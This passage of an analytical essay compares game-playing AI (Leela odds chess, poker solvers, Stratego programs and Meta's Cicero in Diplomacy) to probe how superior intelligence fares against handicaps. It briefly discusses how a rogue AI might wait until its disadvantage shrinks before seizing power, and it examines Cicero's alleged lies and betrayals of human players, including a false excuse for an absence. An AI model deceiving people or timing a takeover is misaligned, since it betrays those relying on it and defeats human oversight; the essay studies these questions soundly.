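With ordinary search, Leela won less often when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800. In the earlier tests of Leela and KataGo, more search had made the programs stronger or more consistent. Here it improved Leela's play against a perfect opponent, but Leela's actual opponent was not perfect. Search contempt also added about 150 Elo points to the programs' ratings against people online. The change doesn't require a new network, so the gain suggests that searching as if opponents would reply perfectly had weakened the programs' play, even after special training had made the positions familiar.

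### How much Leela can give away

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a test in slow, supervised games. On November 29, 2025, 19 strong players met at a Jerusalem chess club to play Leela. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Leela played without a rook in 31 of the 38 games, winning 18 of these, drawing 8 and losing 5, for a score of 71%. Its opponents' FIDE ratings averaged 2,166, and by the Elo formula a 71% score corresponds to a rating 155 points higher, so Leela performed at 2,321, which is master level. It did so while moving at blitz speed and playing up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Its true level may have been slightly higher, because many of its opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings.

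The people who won had to play almost perfectly. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's choices. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds scored at least 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

Leela does even better when its opponents have less time. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes per side plus two seconds per move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a blitz match 14–2 at knight odds. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then expected the larger handicap of a rook to make more of a difference, but he lost the rook-odds match too, 9.5–4.5. He drew a match at queen odds with even less time.

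The chess programmer Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz results prove little because people make careless errors at that speed. Kaufman accepted that Leela would perform several hundred points lower in long games. At rook odds the difference seems to be about 600 points, since Leela's performance rating was 2,909 in the grandmaster blitz games and 2,321 in Jerusalem. Grandmaster Awonder Liang also did better in the slower games of his knight-odds match, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He drew four and lost six of the ten fastest games, but won one and drew three of the others. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that Benjamin then played eight long games at knight odds, winning two, losing one and drawing five.

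In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played with three minutes per side. Kaufman then added one second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2,700, won 20–14. A second challenge, with Leela missing both knights, opened on March 21.

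These are the developers' estimates of the rating a person needs to score 50%:

| Leela's handicap | Time control | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two knights | Classical | About 2,000 (FIDE) |
| Rook | Classical | About 2,400 (FIDE) |
| Knight | Classical | About 2,600 (FIDE) |
| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | Blitz | About 2,800 (Lichess) |
| Queen, Leela playing White | Blitz | 2,767 (Lichess) |
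| Queen, Leela playing Black | Blitz | 2,607 (Lichess) |

The two-knight estimate is a guess based on very few games. The last two figures come from a survey of games in March and April 2025, which Kaufman cites in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. The network has improved since then. Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE ratings. In the 2026 challenge, a performance of 2,860 on Lichess corresponded to about 2,580 on FIDE's blitz scale.

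titotal's experiment looks quite different beside these numbers. titotal had a Lichess rating of 1,600 in rapid chess, so Stockfish's score of about 10% at queen odds was a performance of roughly 1,200. By the end of 2024, Leela was performing at 2,000 to 2,700 with the same handicap, depending on the time control. The queen was enough to beat a superhuman engine that plays as if its opponent were perfect, but it would probably not have saved titotal from one trained to play people from behind.

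### Handicaps at which Leela still loses

The special training let Leela overcome a much larger shortage of pieces, but there was still a limit. In the discussion under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess describes facing Leela without its bishops and knights. The reader managed one stalemate in nine games and then won. With only a queen and two rooks, Leela had few ways to create complications. Once a few more pieces were gone, the reader could check that every move Leela might make was harmless. The reader would have expected to lose if Leela had been missing its queen and a knight instead, because it would have had two more pieces.

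The online results probably make Leela look somewhat better than it is. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who are losing often keep playing. Many players also copy Leela's fast pace, although they would play better if they used more of their time.

Another participant in the queen-for-knight discussion pointed out that Leela can win from such bad positions only if its opponent makes mistakes. The challenge rules exclude anyone suspected of consulting an engine, presumably because an ordinary engine with that much extra material would hardly ever lose. This fits titotal's suggestion that a weaker but controllable AI could help people use their advantage.

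Leela also depends on an accurate model of its opponents. In July 2025 the developers gave the queen-odds program a new network that had scored well against other programs. Kaufman (2025), in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, reports that "countless weak players" who had never beaten the old version began to win, and the developers went back to the old network within days. They didn't understand why the new one had failed, though one regular opponent noticed that it accepted exchanges much more readily. The developers had a small proxy problem themselves, because they had chosen the network by its results against programs when they wanted it to beat people.

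### From chess to other conflicts

Miles's claim is too strong if it means resources never matter, since even the improved Leela loses when it gives away enough material. But anyone who had used titotal's results to set a safe handicap would have set it far too low. The handicap Leela could overcome also grew quickly. When the developers created the program for games with several missing pieces, they expected players rated around 2,400 on Lichess to give it a good fight at knight odds. By July 2025, an upgraded version missing two bishops or knights had won 19 of 22 games against opponents of about that strength or higher and drawn the other 3.

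The analogy leaves out much of what intelligence could do in a real conflict. titotal acknowledged that secret information, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies would favor the more intelligent side. Leela can't hide its pieces, invent new ones or win over its opponent's. A reader of titotal's essay added that a rogue AI would not announce itself when it was weakest. In odds chess, both players know the handicap before the first move, but an AI that could choose when to act might wait until most of its disadvantage was gone.

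Other differences favor people. Leela's networks learned from hundreds of thousands of practice games, and the developers could correct a bad version after it lost. An AI trying to seize power might get only one attempt, with no earlier chance to test how people would respond. Its disadvantage could also be far larger than a missing queen. titotal imagines the world's militaries acting together against an AI that still runs on servers they can bomb.

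Nobody knows how to convert material odds in chess into soldiers, money or electricity. titotal thought that a queen must be equivalent to far more than a 30% advantage in people, because generals have often won while badly outnumbered. Even within chess, the value of an extra piece depends on the player's skill. titotal quotes an estimate by Kaufman that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece by accident.

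## Libratus and Pluribus: bluffing and protection against exploitation

Leela's odds networks win by modeling the mistakes people make. The strongest poker programs instead look for a strategy that loses as little as possible to the best conceivable opponent, and they mostly ignore who their actual opponent is. Such a strategy has to include bluffing, because opponents soon stop calling a player who only bets with strong hands.

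### A bluff worked out in numbers

Suppose there is $60 in the pot. Ann holds an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Bob holds a king. Both know this, but only Ann can see which card she has. She can check, in which case the higher card takes the pot, or she can bet $30. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or pay $30 to call and compare cards.

Ann should always bet with an ace. If she never bets with a queen, Bob will fold to every bet, so she wins $60 with an ace and nothing with a queen, an average of $30 a hand. If she always bets with a queen, Bob will always call, so she wins $90 with an ace and loses $30 with a queen, which also averages $30.

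Ann does better if she sometimes bluffs. A call wins Bob $90 when she has a queen and costs him $30 when she has an ace, so he breaks even when a quarter of her bets are bluffs. Aces and queens are equally common and she bets every ace, so she should bet one queen in three. If Bob calls, she then averages $90 with aces and −$10 with queens. If he folds, she averages $60 with aces and $20 with queens. She averages $40 a hand in both cases, so Bob can't reduce her winnings by changing how often he calls.

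Bob has a matching strategy, which is to call two bets in three. A bluff then wins $60 a third of the time and loses $30 the rest of the time, for an average of zero. In general, Ann should bet a queen with probability bet/(pot + bet), and Bob should call with probability pot/(pot + bet):

| Ann's bet | Queens she bets | Bets Bob calls | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 | $40 |
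| $60 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | $45 |
| $120 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 | $50 |
| $540 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | $57 |

Ann hides her card because bets that reveal it earn less. Nothing in this calculation rewards her for giving Bob a false belief. Her bluffs make no money on average, but they get Bob to call when she has an ace. A program that maximizes its winnings against a competent opponent will therefore learn to conceal information even without a motive to deceive, so concealment isn't evidence of such a motive.

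### Counterfactual regret minimization

Real poker has far too many decisions to solve by hand. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimization. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, noted in 2019 that every competitive Texas hold'em program of the previous six years had used some form of it. It works as follows:

1. The program plays against itself, choosing at random to begin with.
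2. After each hand, it goes back over its decisions and calculates what every other action would have earned on average, given both players' current strategies.
3. It subtracts what its own strategy earned at that point and adds the difference to a running total for the action, called its regret. (The full method weights each difference by how likely the deal and the opponent are to lead to that situation.)
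4. The next time it reaches the same decision, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals.

Suppose Ann starts by betting half her queens and Bob by calling half her bets. A bluff of $30 then earns $15 on average, checking earns nothing, and her mixture of the two earns $7.50. Her regret is 7.5 for bluffing and −7.5 for checking, so in the second round she bluffs with every queen. A third of her bets in the first round were bluffs, more than the quarter at which calling breaks even, so Bob now calls every time. Bluffing loses $30 in the second round, which raises the regret for checking by 30, to 22.5. In the third round Ann bluffs with 7.5/(7.5 + 22.5) of her queens, or 25%.

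The rates keep swinging, but their averages approach one in three for Ann's bluffs and two in three for Bob's calls. Mathematicians have proved that in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, these averages approach an equilibrium strategy. Ordinary self-play, the method behind KataGo, has no such guarantee.

### Cepheus

In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) applied an improved version of regret minimization to the smallest form that people play competitively, which has two players and fixed bet sizes. This game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 computers and produced Cepheus, a program with an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the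 compulsory bet that sets the stakes.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player. Playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years comes to about 61 million hands. The standard deviation is about 5 big blinds per hand, so the player's average result would have a standard error of 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind (mbb). An edge has to be about 1.64 times that, or 1.05 mbb per hand, to show up reliably, and Cepheus gives away less than that.

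This guarantee covers even opponents who know the whole strategy. Visitors to the program's website could inspect the strategy and play against it. Over two years and 3.56 million hands, Cepheus won 170 mbb per hand. Many visitors were weak or soon left, but even the best fifth of those who played at least 500 hands lost 87 mbb per hand. A professional typically hopes to win about 50 mbb per hand from a weaker opponent.

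Earlier programs show that such results are a poor measure of exploitability. Polaris, which narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, lost only 22 mbb per hand when it played Cepheus, although a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb per hand from it.

### Strong programs that lost to a simple test

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decision points to more than 10^160. Programs of the mid-2010s therefore solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched the real situation to the nearest one in the simplified version. At the main computer poker competition in 2016, the three best programs played each other closely, with every match among them decided by fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

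Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, asked how much an opponent could win from such programs. The perfect counter-strategy was too large to compute, so they built a rough one called local best response, which can look up how the program would play any hand. After each of the program's actions, it updates the probabilities of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. It then looks one action ahead, assumes no further betting, and takes the option with the highest expected winnings. To evaluate a bet, it weighs the chance of a fold against the result of a call, using much the same arithmetic as Ann. Because local best response plays by the rules, a perfect exploiter would win at least as much on average, so its average winnings are a minimum for the program's exploitability.

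Here are its largest winnings against each program, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Program | Loss to local best response (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 ± 152 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 ± 156 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 ± 122 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, but against this opponent each lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. Like KataGo, both programs had enormous weaknesses that did not show in their strong results against ordinary opponents, although here the exploiter needed access to the program's strategy.

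Local best response can show that a program is exploitable, but not that it is safe. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that treated every hand separately but planned for only a few bet sizes. Restricted to those sizes, local best response lost 536 mbb per hand, even though a perfect exploiter would have won 90. When local best response could choose from dozens of other sizes, it won 2,403.

### Libratus

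The remedy was to work out a new strategy during each hand, for the exact cards and bets on the table. A chess program does this by searching ahead, but the same kind of search fails when information is hidden. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will choose each option a third of the time. Every choice then appears to be worth zero, so the program may always play rock, and an opponent who notices will always play paper. The value of a choice in these games depends on how often the program makes it, including in situations that didn't occur this time.

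Brown and Sandholm (2017) addressed this problem in Libratus, their program for two-player no-limit hold'em. Libratus used regret minimization to compute a rough plan for the whole game in advance. Late in a hand, it solved the remaining part again in much finer detail. In this second calculation, the opponent could, with any hand they might hold, take the payoff estimated from the old plan instead of playing on against the new one. This pushed the program away from strategies that do better against some hands by becoming weaker against others. If every estimate is off by at most Δ, the new strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than the lowest achievable by changing only those later parts of the game. When the opponent bet an amount the plan didn't include, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that exact amount.

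Brown and Sandholm measured the effect in poker games small enough that they could calculate exploitability exactly. In one game, re-solving the last betting round raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb per hand without the extra option, and lowered it to 10 with the option. In a test with an unplanned bet size, exploitability was 1,465 when the program rounded the bet and 119 when it solved for the actual amount.

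In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. It won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each of them. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard error as 39 mbb per hand.

The professionals were looking for weaknesses. They could share what they found, bring in outside help and analyze hands with any software they liked. Each evening they received a record of every hand Libratus had held, including those it had folded, and they coordinated tests of unusual bet sizes. Among the bet sizes far from those in its existing plan, Libratus took up to three that the professionals had used most and computed responses to them overnight. These repairs approximated equilibrium play, so they were meant to work against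 any opponent, whereas the patches to KataGo trained it to resist particular attacks.

Dharna and colleagues quote Noam Brown recalling that Libratus surprised its opponents by sometimes betting around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then think for five minutes about whether to call. Strong players had avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad play, but the experts left the match saying they would use them more. Ann's game shows how overbets can work. The larger her bet, the more often she can bluff and the more she wins, though the game exaggerates her advantage by always letting her know whether she has the better card. Libratus's overbets are good evidence for the claim about unforeseen strategies, because experts had rejected overbetting, it proved to be good, and they understood it soon after seeing it.

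Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues built ReBeL, which works without solving a small version of the game in advance. Like AlphaZero, it combines self-play with search, but it searches over what both players could believe about the hidden cards. It provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and it beat local best response by 881 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 94. Given the limits of that test, the theoretical guarantee and the exact results in small games are better evidence of safety from exploitation than the winning margin.

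### Why six players are different

With two players, an equilibrium strategy protects you because your opponent can't gain by departing from equilibrium, and you lose only what your opponent gains. With three players, one opponent's mistake can cost both of you money, which goes to the third player. Two opponents can also cooperate against you.

There may also be many equilibria, and players who each follow a different one may not end up in equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one and takes their place in it, they will probably be unevenly spaced, and some could do better by moving. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium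 strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, to beat strong humans consistently. It computed its basic strategy in eight days on one server, for about $144. During play it searches ahead, allowing for each player to switch among four styles later in the hand. Before acting, it also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't reveal which one it has.

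These are the main results against people:

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Winnings (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Website visitors | 3.56 million | 170 | About 3 |
| Libratus | Four specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | 39 |
| Pluribus, one copy | Five professionals at the table | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Pluribus, five copies | One professional at the table | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

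Thirteen professionals took turns in the third test, and Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands in the fourth. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck from the results. Pluribus's margin over the five professionals was still only about two standard errors, so its true advantage might have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 100.

Pluribus's performance held steady over the 12 days, which suggests that its opponents did not find a serious weakness. But they didn't know who else was playing and couldn't plan together, as the professionals facing Libratus could. The result shows that a method can work well in games where its guarantee doesn't hold. It provides little evidence about how Pluribus would do against five people who had agreed to cooperate against it.

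### Fog of War chess and Stratego

The techniques in Libratus require tracking everything the players might know, which is manageable in poker because there are only 1,326 possible private hands. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player may have to consider a million possible positions, and that number can reach 10^18 when the players must also reason about what each other knows.

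*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. Obscuro samples a few hundred of the possible positions, leaving out those that matter only through long chains of "I think that you think", and computes an approximate equilibrium for the rest. It can bluff. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varied strength and beat the top-ranked human 16–4.

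These shortcuts mean Obscuro loses the strict guarantee, because the positions it leaves out are occasionally relevant. Obscuro also limits its own randomness by choosing among at most three moves. With this limit, it scored 70% over 1,000 games against a version without the limit, but the limit may also make it easier to exploit. When Brown and Sandholm similarly removed rare actions from Libratus's plan, it did better against a program that couldn't adapt, but they warned that it also became more predictable and therefore more exploitable.

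Stratego hides even more information than poker, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which reached the level of human experts by approximating an equilibrium through self-play, without search. The best human players were still stronger until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, introduced Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. Over three weeks, it won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had time between games to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship.

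Its training shows how self-play can go wrong in such games. Sokota and colleagues added a penalty that kept the program's choices fairly random, and gradually relaxed the penalty during training. When they relaxed it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play then lost most of its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

Still, a program can beat the best people at a game of hidden information without being trained to approach an equilibrium. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game by plain self-play, rewarding only wins and losses. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. But matches like these don't measure exploitability. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II had beaten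 top players, who then learned to beat them. They suggested this might be because the programs' training methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

### The price of safety

Cepheus is strong evidence that a program can play without errors that people can exploit. The bound on Cepheus covers every possible opponent, which is more than efficiency requires. This bound was attainable because the goal was exact, the game was small enough to solve, and the method directly targeted the worst case. KataGo's goal of winning was equally exact, but its training did not target the worst case.

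Playing this safely means giving up some winnings against weak opponents. If Bob always folds, Ann's equilibrium strategy still earns $40 a hand, but she could earn $60 by betting every queen. If he always calls, she could earn $45 by never bluffing. Real programs give up much more. A perfect exploiter could have won 441 mbb per hand from Hyperborean 2009, an earlier program from the University of Alberta, but Cepheus won only 19 from it.

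A person who knows an opponent's habits can therefore name a better strategy than the program's. If the goal is to win as much as possible from that opponent, the program violates instrumental efficiency in a way people can predict. Brown and Sandholm chose to accept this loss, because exploiting an opponent means leaving the equilibrium, which makes the player exploitable too. For example, if Ann starts betting every queen and Bob responds by calling every time, her average falls to $30. Brown and Sandholm also found that existing methods needed too many hands to learn an opponent's weaknesses as quickly as people do.

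Equilibrium play also guarantees a player only the value of the starting position. That is enough in poker, where players take turns in each seat, but not for a chess program that starts without its queen.

A program can bet a queen on one hand, check it on the next, and still be coherent. Against a sound opponent both actions are worth the same, so an expected-utility maximizer could choose either. Regret minimization also makes the program's choices with different hands fit together, because an opponent could profit if they didn't.

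But an agent that maximized its expected winnings would also learn from experience. After watching Bob fold to a thousand bets in a row, it would bluff much more often. Cepheus and Pluribus never change their strategies in response to an opponent. They behave like expected-utility maximizers that are permanently certain their opponents play well.

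## Cicero and Diplomacy: negotiating with people

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe on the eve of the First World War. Each player starts with three or four units, each an army or a fleet. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers, and a player who controls 18 supply centers wins. Every turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who can promise each other anything, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. All players then reveal their written orders at the same time.

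A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. A lone unit can't push out a defender of equal strength, so attackers need support, often from another country. The support order has to match the attack exactly, so if two allies agree to attack Austria but give orders for different moves, the attack fails.

Many games end in a draw or at a time limit. One common scoring system then squares each player's number of supply centers and divides the result by the sum of the players' squares. If the surviving players have 10, 8, 8 and 8 centers, the leader scores 100/292, or 34%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

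In Diplomacy, two players can both gain at the expense of a third, which is impossible in chess or two-player poker. Players therefore need allies, but those allies have good reasons to betray them because only one player can win in the end.

### Winning among copies and losing among people

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned by self-play without human games. In "no-press" Diplomacy, players can't talk, so they can signal only through their moves. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. It was still exploitable, since a program trained only to beat it won 90.5% of their games.

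The seven-player game went differently. The researchers put one program in a game with six copies of another, such as SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games:

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | A second DORA | 7.5% |
| A second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

Six copies of DORA easily beat a lone SearchBot, but a lone DORA playing against SearchBots scored below average. It did even worse against a second DORA, trained in the same way from a different random starting point. This is probably because players can coordinate in many ways, and each group settles on its own conventions. Similarly, a driver who has only practiced keeping left will do badly where everyone keeps right.

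Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even unlimited computing power would not solve this problem. A program that learned a cooperative game with free conversation entirely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. They also found that programs trained without a penalty for departing from human play became less human-like as training continued.

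More optimization is therefore not always better. DORA became very good at winning among copies of itself, but this was only a proxy for winning among people. A program can address this without optimizing less if it optimizes against a realistic model of its human partners and opponents, much as Leela's odds networks do.

### A penalty for unusual play

Bakhtin and colleagues built on a method called piKL. It starts with an "anchor", a network trained to imitate human players. The program then looks for a strategy π that maximizes

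expected value − λ × D(π, τ),

where τ is the anchor's strategy and D measures how far π departs from it. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. For fixed estimates of each move's value Q, the best strategy chooses each move with probability proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ).

Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time. B is worth 0.1 more than A, on a scale where winning outright is worth 1. With λ = 1, the program chooses B 22% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it chooses B 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.01, it almost always chooses B.

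The researchers' program, Diplodocus, models a population of players with different values of λ, some of whom play much as people do while others focus more on maximizing their score. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with a λ of only 0.0001, so the penalty for departing from human-like play affects its predictions of other players far more than its own moves.

They tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a no-press tournament with 62 people. Each program played 50 games, always against six humans:

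| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human-like penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to imitations of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The results show that Diplodocus could play with people at an expert level, while the program that had beaten top players at the two-player game was mediocre. They don't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, because the margins are one standard error.

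### How Cicero works

Meta's Cicero added conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), describe a system that repeats four steps:

1. **Predicting the other players.** A network trained on human games estimates each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation. Cicero adjusts these estimates with piKL, which shifts them toward moves that benefit the player concerned. If England promises to retreat but would gain by attacking, Cicero may predict an attack without first deciding whether the message was a lie.
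2. **Planning a move.** Cicero looks for the move with the best expected result against those predictions, with a small penalty for moves that people would rarely make. Its estimates of who is winning come from self-play without conversation, which also penalized departures from human play.
3. **Writing messages.** A language model receives an "intent", consisting of moves for Cicero and for the recipient. For the current turn, Cicero's part is the move it actually plans. The recipient's part is the move that would help Cicero most, among those the recipient seems likely to make.
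4. **Filtering.** Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and another check looks for messages that contradict the intent. A further filter predicts how each message would change the other players' moves and discards those that would make Cicero's plan less valuable.

Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

Meta trained the language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on 40,408 online games containing 12.9 million messages. Players often lie, so their actual moves would have been misleading labels for their messages. Meta used a second model to infer the moves each message implied, and trained that model on situations in which players seemed to be telling the truth.

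Experts judged 93% of a sample of Cicero's unfiltered messages to be consistent with its planned moves. In a separate test, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of the messages it was supposed to remove.

The penalty on Cicero's own moves was small (λ = 0.003). A move that people choose a hundred times less often than another needs to be only about 0.014 better on the same scale (0.003 × ln 100) for Cicero to prefer it.

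### How good Cicero was

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its 82 opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It finished in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

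Cicero played at a strong human level, but it was not clearly better than the best people. One regular player finished ahead of it, and the league's players varied in strength. The claim that Cicero scored more than twice as much as its opponents is less impressive than it sounds, because the scores in a game add up to 100%. Cicero's average of 25.8% left the other six players with an average of about 12.4%. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% expected from an average player.

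Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero again in 24 games, with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Whichever country it played, it averaged more supply centers than people did, ranging from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria. This suggests very strong tactics, but the setup may have helped Cicero because the copies shared conventions with each other. DORA's results show how much that can matter.

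To see how much conversation contributed, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Messages limited to game actions helped most, but they gained the communicating copies only 0.2 supply centers more than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. The results suggest that Cicero's strength came mostly from planning. They don't prove that conversation was useless in the league, since copies of the same program may have less need to talk than people do.

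Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Before each negotiation, the researchers asked the human players which moves they planned, to see whether suggestions changed those plans. When a suggestion differed from their plans, players adopted it 21.1% of the time if it came from another person and 10.9% of the time if it came from Cicero.

### The dispute over honesty

Meta's case for Cicero's honesty depends on each message reflecting the move Cicero currently intends to make, which should make the message true when Cicero sends it. Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The team, posting as MetaAI_Official in an online question session, wrote that Cicero may change its mind about its moves but doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

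Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts from Cicero's games and called Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero had planned the betrayal before it made the alliance.

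Stating a false intention is different from changing plans later. If Cicero promised to support England while planning to help Germany, it misrepresented its intention. If it planned to support England when it sent the message and switched afterward, it broke a promise that was true when made. The transcript would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require comparing each message with Cicero's plan at the time.

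The forum essay *we need to talk about cicero* explains how Cicero could have passed such a test and still betrayed England. Cicero replanned after every message, so it could have switched sides several times in one conversation while each message matched its plan at the time. The essay argues that this is a poor defense, because someone who changes their mind after promising to share an apartment can still warn their prospective housemate, but Cicero left England relying on the old promise.

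Cicero's design had other gaps. The planner chose the intent only for the current turn. A model that imitated people supplied the moves Cicero discussed for later turns, so a promise about next year could be unconnected to any plan. An intent was also a list of moves, which is a poor way to represent a promise to defend someone if a third player attacks.

These details also weaken the charge of premeditation. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model its effect on longer-term relationships, so it could not plan a false friendship over several game years. Within one turn, however, it could favor a message because of how the recipient would react, which made it capable of a short deception like the one England suffered.

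Park and colleagues give two other kinds of example. In one, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero broke the agreement, but that doesn't show that its original offer was false. In the other, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false whatever Cicero was planning. The filters checked plans for moves, which a story about a phone call couldn't contradict. The language model most likely imitated an excuse people give, although the excuse may also have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

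Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions of its own. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise classifies Cicero by what it leads others to accept, not by what its designers wanted. Under such a definition, the filter that hides hostile plans is evidence that Cicero deceives, even if every message it lets through is true. This definition is a sensible way to judge the effect on other players, but it doesn't settle whether Meta's narrower claim about intentions was correct.

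A few striking examples also don't show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted how often players said they would make a move and then did something else:

| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments per message |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% |

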